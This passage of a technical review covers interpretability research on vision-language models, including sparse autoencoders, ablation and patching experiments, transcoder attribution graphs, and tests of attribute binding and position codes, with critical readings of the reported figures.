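| 20 | 65.6 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.9 | 31.9 | 17.5 |

Agreement improved by 1.1 to 4.3 percentage points, but the share of features with one meaning in both images and text fell at three of the four layers. The structured SAE mostly turned features that fired on both into features that fired only on images. This may describe the model more accurately, but it does not give an overseer more concepts to read in both modalities.

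### Does the split belong to the model or to the dictionary?

Papadimitriou and colleagues themselves point out that an SAE can make a shared direction look like a text feature. TopK keeps only the largest strengths, so a small difference in strength can determine whether a feature fires at all. If captions about giraffes produce a strength of 0.32 on some feature, photographs of giraffes produce 0.28, and a feature needs about 0.30 to be kept, the feature will fire only for the captions, even though its direction barely distinguishes them from the photographs. When the researchers used each feature's direction to classify vectors as images or text, many features that fired for only one modality did little better than chance.

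Dhimoïla and colleagues also found that the way alignment divides between shared and single-modality features depends heavily on the dictionary. Their SAEs rebuilt the vectors about equally well with and without the reward for sharing, but divided the alignment very differently. They also tested both versions on artificial data in which some concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities. The standard SAE matched the true pattern of feature use with an accuracy of 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the version with the reward. A standard SAE can therefore miss shared features that exist, and the reward only partly corrects this.

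Some of the separation comes from the model, since researchers can measure the modality gap directly on the vectors, without a dictionary. The differences in direction are harder to attribute to the model, because two SAEs trained on the same vectors also differ. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on SigLIP2 with different random seeds and matched their features as well as possible. The average cosine similarity was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active ones, which account for about 99% of the total activation strength.

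These figures give a rough idea of the noise. Retraining alone produces a cosine distance of about 0.08 for frequent features, far below the 0.42 of the baseball pair. For rare features such as "yaks", it produces distances above 0.42, so a difference between image and text directions would mean little. A fairer baseline would train two SAEs on the same model's image activations and match their features by correlation, as Lee and colleagues did across modalities.

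Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, recorded feature strengths before applying TopK to avoid its effect. They trained separate SAEs on 21 encoders. For each feature of one encoder, they found the highest correlation with any feature of another, then averaged these correlations, giving stronger features more weight. Across all layers of the large encoders, the average on COCO was 0.46 between image encoders and 0.37 between text encoders, but only 0.20 from image to text and 0.17 from text to image.

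In the last layers alone, the averages within a modality fell to about 0.26, while those across modalities stayed about the same. Most of what the modalities share is therefore present by the last layer, where it is not much less than what two image encoders share. But the result depends on the captions, since the last-layer averages across modalities dropped to 0.12 with captions collected from the web.

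Joint training did not guarantee matching features. SigLIP2's jointly trained image and text encoders scored 0.17 in one direction and 0.05 in the other, while DINOv2 and BERT, a text-only model, scored 0.23 and 0.18 without any joint training. SigLIP2's text features correlated poorly with those of every image encoder in the comparison, so the cause may be that text encoder rather than the training method. Either way, an encoder pair can be very good at matching images with captions even when individual features in one encoder have no close counterparts in the other. The loss rewards similar vectors, which many partly aligned features can produce together.

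Training with captions seems to change which features an image encoder learns. Cornet and colleagues looked for features in CLIP's image encoder that also appeared in other encoders trained with captions, but not in encoders trained only on images. One such feature responded to horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis, which look different but are all things people ride. Another responded to elephants, zebras and giraffes, apparently because they are all African animals.

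The number of single-modality features in a dictionary is a poor measure of how separately a model represents images and text. Better evidence comes from the modality gap, which does not depend on an SAE, and from differences between frequent features, which persist after retraining.

### From joint embeddings to generative models

The finding that single-modality features can be deleted without harm may not hold for generative models, because their loss has no term that compares visual tokens with words, and further layers process the tokens before the model answers. To answer a question about a picture, such a model may need a feature for texture or position that no caption mentions. Both Dhimoïla et al. and Lee et al. limit their conclusions to models with two encoders.

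In the plain SAEs that Liao and colleagues trained, 66–77% of the features were active for both modalities, whereas in joint embeddings most features belonged to one. Part of this difference comes from the measure. Liao and colleagues counted a feature as multimodal if both its images and its texts could be summarised, even if it responded much more strongly to one modality. Only about 30% of these features had image and text summaries that agreed. One good match responded to tall, ornate clock towers in images and to "Big Ben" in text. In the structured SAE, another feature responded to the faces of pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text, so a label based on the text alone would have been wrong for the images.

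Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, found far fewer shared concepts in another generative model, LLaVA-NeXT-8B. They examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE at layer 24, using a larger model to generate one description from the images that activated a feature and another from the texts. They counted a feature as multimodal if the two descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 under both CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model. They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, so fewer than 5% of the features with a usable description were shared.

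That figure depends largely on the threshold. A threshold of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal features, and 0.9 only 23. Liao and colleagues estimate 20–25% for a plain SAE, but they studied a different model and used a language model to judge whether descriptions agreed. Because the definitions differ so much, neither number reliably estimates how many concepts a generative model shares between image and text.

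The problem with detectors built from text carries over more easily, because it follows from geometry alone. The size of the angle between image and text directions inside a generative model is unknown and probably depends on the layer. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens at early layers resemble text from deeper layers, so a feature learned from text at an early layer may fit those tokens badly, even if the model later uses one direction for both. Until someone has measured the angle for a given concept and layer, anyone who uses a text feature to monitor images should first set its threshold and test it on images.

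## Interventions that trace image regions to words

A visual token that a lens decodes as "clock" may play no part in the model's answer "clock", which could have come from neighbouring tokens or from the question. The decoded word may even be a by-product of the language model's processing. Neo and colleagues found that the logit lens decoded some background tokens in a picture of apples as numbers. The numbers still appeared after the researchers removed those tokens' content, so they cannot have come from those patches. Researchers therefore use several kinds of intervention to find out which vectors an answer depends on.

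### Removing, blocking and patching

Ablation removes the information in chosen tokens. If S is the set of tokens to remove, the language model receives

e_i' = ē for tokens in S, and e_i' = e_i for all others

where ē is the average of many visual tokens from other images. Researchers use an average because visual tokens have much longer vectors than words, and a vector of zeros would be unlike any input from training. If "clock" becomes unlikely without the clock-face tokens but not without equally many random ones, the answer depended on them. Ablation does not show which path the information took.

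Blocking attention tests a path. In each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between positions, position r reads from position c with a weight proportional to

exp( q_r · k_c / √d + M_rc )

where q_r and k_c are vectors that the head computes for the two positions, d is their length, and M_rc is normally 0 for earlier positions. Setting M_rc to −∞ makes the weight 0. The clock-face vector stays as it was, but position r can no longer read it in the layers where the block applies.

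Activation patching copies a vector from one run of the model into a second run, whose input differs in one respect, to test whether the second run's answer changes to match the first's.

### A worked example of patching

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, patched attention heads using pairs of photographs. The source photograph showed an object, and in the base photograph an image model had painted background over it. For each head, the researchers copied its output at the positions of the prompt from the source run into the base run. They then computed the mediation fraction:

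MF = (P_base − P_patched) / (P_base − P_source)

P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by its probability. A fraction of 1 means the head alone restores the source answer, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means the patch makes the answer less likely.

Take the tower photograph, a copy with the clock painted out, and the question "Is there a clock in this image?" Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.8 for the source, 0.1 for the base, and 0.2 for the base after the patch. The three perplexities are 1.25, 10 and 5, so

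MF = (10 − 5) / (10 − 1.25) = 0.57

The head appears to account for more than half of the effect, but patching it raises the probability of "Yes" only from 0.1 to 0.2, a seventh of the way to 0.8. In log probability, the patch covers a third of the distance. The mediation fraction is therefore useful for ranking heads, but we should not read it as the share of the answer that a head produces. The fractions of several heads also need not add up to 1, because heads can duplicate one another's effects or depend on one another.

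### Where the object information sits

Neo and colleagues used ablation to find which visual tokens carry the information about an object. They selected simple COCO photographs with one small object of interest and kept only those where the model named the object but failed to do so when noise covered it. This excluded photographs where the model could name the object from the background alone. They then removed different subsets of LLaVA 1.5's 576 visual tokens and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

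| Tokens removed | Average number | Image descriptions | Yes/no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest influence on the answer, by gradient | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Information about an object is mostly in and around the object's own position. Removing the register tokens, which have unusually long vectors, had almost no effect, even though earlier research suggested that vision encoders use them to store information about the whole image. Most answers survived the removal of the object's own tokens, but removing the adjacent tokens as well made a large difference. Looking only at the tokens on a clock face would therefore miss some of what the model has encoded about the clock.

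The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions all correspond to fractions of about 40 images, so they seem to come from a much smaller sample than the 4,318 images that passed the filters. Schaumlöffel and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with 2,248 objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B named 58.1% of the objects when all visual tokens were present, 19.4% when the object's tokens were removed, and 56.6% when equally many random tokens were removed. InternVL-3.5-8B, a newer model with a different encoder and language model, named 83.3% with all tokens present, 33.2% without the object's tokens, and 82.6% without a random third of all its visual tokens.

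They also shuffled the visual tokens before the language model received them. When they shuffled the whole image, LLaVA-1.5-7B named slightly more objects than before (62.4%), but its score for drawing a box around the object fell from 35.3 to 1.9. The model can therefore name objects without the token order, but needs it to locate them.

Shuffling the tokens within an object had no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes. When the researchers copied random object tokens into the surrounding area, every model's boxes grew to include them. They conclude that an object's tokens act as a container, marking the object's extent regardless of how they are arranged. In InternVL, however, shuffling within the object reduced the score from 72.6 to 37.7, so the arrangement does matter in that model. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) applies the same kind of ablation to questions about the relative positions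 of two objects.

### Heads that find the named region

When a question is about the clock, some part of the language model has to connect the word "clock" with the right visual tokens. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) looked for attention heads that do this. The researchers gave models an image and a phrase describing one object in it, then recorded how strongly the last text token attended to each image patch in every head.

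They selected heads by two criteria. The head had to direct enough of its total attention to the image, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attention also had to be concentrated in one place, which they measured by marking all patches with above-average attention and dividing them into connected groups C_i. If P(C_i) is the share of marked patches in group i, the spatial entropy is

H = −Σ_i P(C_i) log P(C_i)

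Twelve marked patches in a single group give an entropy of 0, and three separate groups of four give log 3, or 1.10. The researchers counted how often each head was among the ten with the lowest entropy across 1,000 image-phrase pairs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, heads 24 and 13 in layer 14 ranked first and second.

Neither criterion uses the object's true location, so a head could pass by always attending to one spot. To rule this out, Kang and colleagues compared the attention maps with the true outlines of the objects. Heads that were selected more often also tended to match the outlines better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. They call the most often selected heads localisation heads. The combined maps of three such heads were enough to draw boxes around the described objects. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a standard test of this task, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 without additional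 training, compared with 87.0 for Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes.

These heads show grounding almost directly, because a person can follow the attention from a phrase to a region. But an attention map shows only where a head attends, and the answer may not depend on the information the head passes on. In Schaumlöffel and colleagues' patching experiments on the LLaVA models, most heads with a mediation fraction clearly different from 0 were in layers 11 to 16, the range that contains the localisation heads. This overlap makes it plausible that the localisation heads affect the answer, although it does not prove that both studies found the same heads. In InternVL, the effective heads were in layers 16 to 22.

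The same researchers describe the heads for naming an object and for locating it as largely distinct, but 20 of the 50 most important heads for each task in LLaVA-1.5-7B were the same. Two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 2.4 on average. Switching off the naming heads also harmed the model's ability to locate objects, which the researchers interpret as a sequence in which the model identifies an object first and then finds its boundaries. But switching off the top 50 naming heads would also switch off 40% of the top 50 locating heads, which would cause some of the harm even without such a sequence. A cleaner test would switch off only the naming heads that are not among the top locating heads.

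### When the information reaches the answer

To find the layers where the information moves, Neo and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, to the object's tokens and those next to them. On their open questions, blocking this attention in layers 1 to 10 changed nothing. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced performance to 82% of its original level, the largest drop for any range. They conclude that the model extracts the object's identity directly from the visual tokens in the middle to late layers.

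Blocking the direct path in every layer still left 67% of the performance, whereas removing the same tokens had made 87% of the correct answers wrong. So much of the information must reach the answer through other positions, such as the words of the question. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention to the object from all positions after the image, including the question. Performance in the LLaVA models fell most when they did this in the early to middle layers.

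Together, the results suggest how information about the clock moves through LLaVA. The vision encoder puts it into the tokens at and around the clock face. In the early to middle layers, attention heads at the question positions read these tokens. The information reaches the last position in the middle to late layers, partly through the question positions and partly from the image tokens directly. In InternVL, heads read the image tokens in later layers, so the layer numbers do not transfer between models.

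### Do image and text tasks use the same components?

Once the information has left the image, the model might process it exactly as it would process the same information from a text. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Same Task, Different Circuits* with five tasks, each in an image version and a text version. In the counting task, the model received either a picture of several objects or a list such as "book tree book cup", and then had to say how many there were of one kind. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

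For each version, they looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to perform the task. A component here is an attention head or a single neuron in an MLP, at a particular position. The researchers estimated how much the answer would change if a component had its activation from a prompt with a different answer. They kept the highest-ranked components and gave all the others their activations from that other prompt. With LD for the difference in logits between the right answer and the other prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit is

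F = (LD_circuit − LD_none) / (LD_full − LD_none)

where "full" is the intact model and "none" is the model with every component replaced. The researchers used the smallest circuit that exceeded 0.8. On average, it contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for images.

The overlap between the circuits for the image and text versions of a task is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same size. Across Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, the average was only 18%. It was close to zero at the positions of the data (the image or the text that replaces it), 12% at the positions of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the answer appears. The 12% is surprisingly low, because the question is worded almost identically in both versions.

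Two circuits with low overlap can still compute the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues exchanged parts of the two circuits, for instance by running the text task with the question components from the image circuit. Faithfulness stayed high when they exchanged the question or answer components, so different components seem to do much the same thing at those stages. If a model has several heads that can do the same job, small differences in ranking could put one in the text circuit and another in the image circuit. Exchanging the data components reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. The model therefore processes the image and the text differently before combining them with the question, and interchangeably afterwards.

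*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports a much larger overlap. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Of the 6,312 neurons that were active in either model during reasoning, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. The two studies measure different things, as the table shows.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
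|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Image and text versions of a task in one VLM | A language model on text problems and a VLM on geometry problems with images |
| What counts as a component | An attention head or MLP neuron at a given position | A row or column of a weight matrix |
| When it counts as important | Its activation from another prompt would change which answer wins | Setting it to zero changes the output vector by more than a threshold |
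| Overlap | 18%, corrected for chance | 74.5% |

The third row probably explains most of the difference. A component that the model needs for every sentence, whatever its content, has a similar activation for both prompts, so Nikankin and colleagues' comparison excludes it. Cui and colleagues' test counts it as important for both models because the output changes a lot without it. Their VLM also processed the written problem and its own written reasoning, so part of the overlap may come from text that both models processed in the same way. The two models also have a common language backbone, so shared weights are likely even if later training on images added nothing in common.

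Cui and colleagues also switched off the shared neurons, and the score on MathVista, a test of mathematical problems with images, fell to 0 in all three VLMs they tested. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers and modules did much less damage. They conclude that the shared neurons are necessary for reasoning and specific to it, but the result supports only the first claim. MathVista contains multiple-choice questions, so a model that could no longer reason but still chose among the options would score above 0. A score of 0 suggests that the models no longer produced usable answers. To show that the neurons are specific to reasoning, the researchers would need to find that the models can still describe a picture without them.

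### Moving late image vectors to earlier layers

Nikankin and colleagues also asked why the models usually did better on the text versions. They compared each visual token with the tokens of the equivalent text in the same layer and took the highest cosine similarity. This similarity rose with depth, but in some models it became high only after the layers where the question tokens took in information from the image. They reasoned that the image vectors might come to resemble text too late for the models to use them fully.

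To test this, they ran the model once and saved the visual tokens' vectors from a later layer. They then ran it again with the saved vectors inserted into an earlier layer, a technique called back-patching. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the best setting for counting moved vectors from around layer 36 to around layer 5. The question's tokens could then attend to image vectors that had already been through most of the model. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap with the text versions of the tasks.

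This shows that the later vectors contain something that helps when it is available earlier. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layers for each task and reported the best, which exaggerates the gain unless a separate set of questions confirms it. The average also depends partly on one result, an increase of 17.8 points for Pixtral-12B on the mood of scenes, and would be about 3.7 points without it.

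The resemblance to text may not be what helps, since back-patching also gives visual tokens more processing. As a control, the researchers applied it to the text versions, where the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. But Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B already answered 97–99% of the text questions on arithmetic and mood correctly, so they could hardly improve. A better control would remove the components that resemble text from the late vectors before inserting them.

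### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Patching a whole head or layer shows that it matters, but not which concept it contributes. Sparse autoencoders separate concepts, but they describe a vector without showing how the model computed it. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates a layer's MLP, so its features are steps in the computation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, trained one for each of the 34 layers in the language model of Gemma-3-4B. For an MLP input x, it computes

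z(x) = TopK( ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) )

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps the 48 largest values. Training makes TC(x) as close as possible to the real MLP's output. The remaining difference, MLP(x) − TC(x), is a separate error term in the analysis.

An attribution graph shows how these features influence one another for one particular prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next words. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

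A_s→t = a_s · w_s→t, with w_s→t = f_dec(s)ᵀ J f_enc(t)

Here a_s is the strength of the source feature and f_dec(s) is the direction it adds to the model's vectors. The matrix J describes how a change at the source reaches the target through the layers in between, and f_enc(t) is the direction the target feature responds to. In an invented example, a "planet" feature with strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Mars" feature contributes 2 to it. If a "red surface" feature contributes 1.2 and a "moon" feature contributes −0.7, the total input to "Mars" is 2.5. The contributions can be summed because the method treats the model as linear around the prompt.

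The method makes the model linear by holding all attention weights at their values for that prompt. The graph can therefore show that information from a patch reached the word "Mars", but it cannot explain why the model attended to that patch. This leaves out the step that localisation heads perform, which is important for questions about grounding.

### Planets and fingers in Gemma 3

With these graphs, Yang and colleagues found that most features in the earlier layers of Gemma-3-4B belonged to one modality. Features that represented both how a thing looks and what it means in text appeared only from around layer 20. For a photograph of Mars with the text "This is the planet", visual features for planets in general led to more specific ones, and then to a joint feature for Mars that contributed most to the predicted word. Some planet features also activated features for rockets and space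 shuttles, although the picture contained neither. An image of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar. The labels of active features are therefore not a reliable list of what is in an image, since a feature can be strongly active for something that is absent.

In the planet example, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the features they had found using a picture of Earth. The later features and the final answer changed to concepts related to Earth. This is good evidence that the visual features contribute to the word, because the researchers predicted the direction of the change, not only that there would be one.

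They also examined a well-known error in which the model, given a picture of a hand with six fingers, completes "The number of fingers in the image is" with 5. In the graph, a path led from the image to the answer through a visual feature for hands and features for the number five. No feature for six or for six objects appeared, and "6" was no more likely than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The model seems to have recognised a hand and recalled how many fingers hands have, without counting.

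The reason the model did not count the fingers is less clear. Other pictures activated features for groups of three objects, so the language model can represent some counts. Yang and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder fails to convey the sixth finger, but they also consider that the language model may receive this information and ignore it. Their main text attributes the error to both causes, with strong hand features outweighing the visual evidence. The lack of a feature for six fingers does not show which explanation is correct, because the transcoder keeps only 48 features per token and may not have learned one. A probe could help by testing whether the encoder's vectors distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands. Yang and colleagues support their account of the fingers with a traced graph. They describe a swap that corrects the answer for the planets, but not for the fingers.

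The evidence is also limited to a single model, and all the interventions used a version of it with transcoders in place of the MLPs. If the transcoders leave out something the original model uses, the original could respond differently. People grouped and named the features by hand and judged the effects of interventions by inspection, so the layer 20 figure is an observation from selected graphs, not an average over a test set. The method also takes a lot of computation. A graph for a simple question took 20 minutes to compute on one H100 GPU, but finding the images and texts that activate its roughly 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours. At that rate, the search would take 20,000 GPU-hours for a thousand answers, not counting the time people need to inspect the features.

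### Grounding and hallucination in the same model

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, by Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), tries to make such graphs more useful for checking answers. The researchers trained transcoders and SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 4B, with 40,960 features each. Both left about 5% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. To find the image patches behind a word in a caption, they computed

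S = Σ_l,i f_i · (d_i · ∇y)

where f_i is the strength of feature i in layer l, d_i is the direction that it adds, and ∇y is the direction in which the word's logit y grows fastest. They then removed the ten patches with the highest scores. In their examples, removing the patches chosen with transcoders lowered the word's probability more than removing those chosen with SAEs.

Damianos and colleagues attribute this to the transcoders' focus on computation, but the formula gives a reason for doubt. The sum of f_i · d_i over all features is the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant, and both methods reconstruct the same output about equally well. If a patch's score is the sum over all its features, the two methods should rank patches in nearly the same order, and any differences would come from the constants and the reconstruction errors. Averaging over many captions would show whether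 the advantage is real.

Their control experiment is more informative. They asked questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" alongside an unrelated photograph and removed the highest-scoring patches. The answer's probability hardly changed, and the graphs had few connections from the image to the answer. So the method did not falsely attribute these answers to the image. Many errors are harder to detect because the question is about the image but the answer comes from expectation rather than the image.

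The researchers tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination, using 150 answers to questions designed to provoke false statements. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier received five properties of each graph, such as the average distance between connected tokens and how evenly the activity was spread over features. It reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning a randomly chosen hallucinated answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. A random classifier scored 0.55 on the same data. With so few answers, sampling error alone could move the result by almost 0.1 in either direction.

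The classifier relies on small differences between hallucinated and correct answers. The average token distance was 64.5 for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones, and the strongest feature accounted for 5.3% of the activity in hallucinated answers and 5.0% in correct ones. Token distance influenced the classifier most, but it may also depend on the length of the question or answer. An AUC of 0.68 is too low to decide whether a particular answer is grounded.

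The features were also hard to label. Only 4 of the 40,960 responded to exactly one vocabulary entry, while about half responded to between 21 and 100. Requiring a single entry is strict, since a good clock feature should respond to "clock", "clocks" and "dial". But 45 features responded to all 2,413 entries in the sample, so their activity doesn't indicate what an image contains.

### Why words appear early and joint features late

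The joint features from layer 20 are compatible with the readings of visual tokens as words at earlier layers, because a vector can resemble a word's vector before the model processes the two alike. LatentLens found suitable descriptions from the input layer on, and Wybitul and colleagues synthesised recognisable images from word vectors at layer 1 of Gemma 3 4B, the model Yang and colleagues traced.

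A lens ranks candidate words, whereas a transcoder feature activates only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose the word "clock" gives an early-layer feature an input of 3, and the feature adds a constant of −1, for a strength of 2. A clock-face token might contain the same "clock" component, worth 3, and a component common to all visual tokens, worth −4. With the constant, the total is −2, so the feature stays at 0. A lens would still return "clock", because the common component lowers the scores of "clock", "dog" and "sofa" by about the same amount. Subtracting the common component, as Wybitul and colleagues did, also reveals the match. Nobody has shown that this exact mechanism keeps image and text features separate in Gemma, but it is one way that early resemblance and separate processing can occur together.

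Circuit analysis supports the same conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues found that the circuits for an image and its text equivalent share almost no components at the positions of the image and the text, but have interchangeable components at the positions of the question and answer. A lens applied to a clock-face token shows what information is available at the image's position. A joint feature that feeds the predicted word belongs to a later stage, when the model has selected the information and is turning it into an answer.

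Layer 20 may not be a fixed boundary. Yang and colleagues found that a picture of an unfinished sum activated features for numbers in lower layers, and they suggest that simple content such as numerals may converge earlier. The transcoders may also exaggerate the separation by splitting one concept into two features, as sparse autoencoders can.

The planet swap replaced visual features with other visual features, and the circuit exchange replaced whole groups of components, so neither experiment shows whether images and text use a single early-layer direction in the same way. Testing this would require removing that direction from the tokens of both a photograph and a sentence.

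## Behavioural tests of binding, written words and missing objects

A model could use a single "red" feature for both photographs and sentences and still not represent which object in a picture is red. Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and the model represents it as the sum of four features:

v = f_red + f_cube + f_blue + f_ball

A picture of a blue cube and a red ball would have the same vector as a picture of a red cube and a blue ball. A lens could correctly return all four words for both pictures, but the model could not determine the cube's colour. Connecting an attribute to the right object is called binding. Researchers test it with images and captions that differ only in the property of interest. Similar tests can show whether a model connects a printed word with the thing it names, and whether it reports objects that are not there.

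### Captions with swapped attributes

Early evidence of binding failures came from CLIP and similar models. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. In one part, a model has to choose between two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door", so guessing gives 50%. CLIP chose correctly in 62% of cases and BLIP, another model, in 88%. When the captions swapped the two sides of a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", most of the four models tested scored near or below chance.

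The same models did well on ordinary image search, even after the researchers shuffled the words of every caption. A batch of training pairs almost never contains both a caption and its swapped version, so an encoder can pick the right caption without using word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues added reordered captions and very similar images to the batches, the models improved.

These tests concern the second sense of "shared", whether matching image and caption vectors are close. A failure could mean that the encoders don't represent binding, or that each represents it in a way the other doesn't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) distinguished between these explanations in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. On three sets of synthetic scenes, CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one with an accuracy of only 0.50–0.56. They then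 trained a linear probe for each type of object to predict its colour or other attribute from the image vector alone. On combinations absent from the probes' training data, the accuracy was 0.95–0.99 for image vectors and 0.99–1.00 for caption vectors.

The baseline should be higher than the 0.12 expected from random guessing among eight attributes, because a vector that encodes the two colours in a scene without binding them to objects still narrows the choice to two. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognise attributes without connecting them to objects, and probes on these encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for captions. So the evidence of binding is strong for images, but weaker for captions than a score of 1.00 suggests.

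CLIP became better at choosing the right caption when its caption vectors were passed through a linear map trained with swapped captions as wrong answers. The image and caption vectors therefore both contained much of the binding information, but encoded it in directions that did not correspond. Someone who saw only the matching test results would probably have concluded that the information was missing.

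Generative models make mistakes similar to CLIP's, even though they keep a separate vector for each patch and so might have avoided them. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) reports that VLMs still struggle with counting and with relations in scenes of several objects. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B to point to objects one at a time in their written output eliminated their binding errors.

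### Position codes that connect attributes to objects

Even with separate patch vectors, a model has to bring the right colour to the position where it produces its answer. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) propose that Qwen2-VL-7B does this with position IDs, internal codes for places in the picture that do not depend on what is there. Text-only language models use similar codes, called binding IDs, to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. To find the colour of the cube, the VLM would first retrieve the code for the cube's place, then use it to read the colour from the right patches.

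The researchers gave the model a picture of coloured shapes and asked it to complete a caption that described all but one of them. At the last position of the prompt, the vectors in layers 19 and 20 grouped by the missing object's location, and those in layers 23 to 27 grouped by its colour and shape.

Patching tested whether the model uses the location. Suppose that object A is on the left and object B on the right, and that the caption already describes A, so the right answer is B. The researchers copied the output of an attention head from a second run in which A and B had changed places. If the head carries the code for "left", the model will look left in the original picture and name A. If it carries B's colour, the answer will stay the same. They scored each head by

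s = (z'_A − z'_B) − (z_A − z_B)

where z and z' are the logits of the two colours before and after the patch. Heads with high scores were mostly in layers 18 to 21. In another experiment, the second run had a new object C in B's place, and heads in layers 21 to 27 transferred C's colour. The order of the layers fits the proposal that the model finds the place first and the colour second.

A more direct test changed the codes themselves. An attention head finds a patch through the patch's key vector k, so Assouel and colleagues computed the average difference between the keys at two places:

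D = average of (k_B − k_A)

They added D to the keys of the patches at A and subtracted it from those at B. When they asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour at B, with an effectiveness of 93–99% across pairs of places. The change worked in layers 21 to 28 but much less well in earlier ones. D is an average over pictures with different contents, so it should contain little besides position. This is therefore good evidence that the model uses a position code to select the patches.

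The codes were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes, which is also when the model makes more binding errors. To test whether weak codes cause the errors, the researchers replaced the vector at the last position in layer 18 with an average vector from trials where the objects were distinct and the target was in the same location.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | Shared features, after replacement |
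|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But the inserted vector already specifies where the missing object is, so the model can skip the first step. The remaining errors probably arise when the model reads the colour and shape. The score of 0.79 for 16 distinct objects shows that similarity between objects is not the only difficulty.

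In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) investigated where the codes come from in five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families. They trained probes on the visual tokens of objects, taken straight after the projection, to predict each object's place in a row or column of three. The probes were almost perfect on new images. They also assigned places to empty background patches, in strips aligned with the objects.

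Exchanging these whole strips between two pictures reliably changed the model's answer, but exchanging only the tokens of the left and right squares did not. In earlier ablation experiments, an object's identity was mostly in and around its own tokens, so identity and location seem to be stored differently. When the researchers removed the location information from the visual tokens, accuracy fell but stayed above the chance level of 33.3%, because the language model built its own position codes in the middle layers. The vision encoder is therefore the main source of the position codes, and the language model acts as a backup.

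The researchers also tested this on photographs from COCO by adding the probes' directions to every visual token. The table gives accuracy on questions about whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another.

| Model | Unchanged | Random directions added | Position directions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.82 |

These are best-case figures because the team chose the strength of the change separately for each question. The scores also seem to leave out any correct answers that the change made wrong, since each new accuracy equals the old one plus the corrected failures. The random directions had the same advantages but corrected far fewer failures (10–13%, compared with 40–55%). Accuracy still improved when the team chose the strength using separate questions.

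Position codes are relevant to the third and fourth senses of "shared". In the caption task, the same kind of code appears at an object's image patches and at the words that describe the object, and the model seems to have retrieved the code at the words from the image. But all the codes in these experiments came from pictures. To show that codes from text play the same causal role, researchers would have to take a code from a written description, such as "the cube is to the left of the ball", and use it to redirect the model's attention in a picture.

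### Printed words and the things they name

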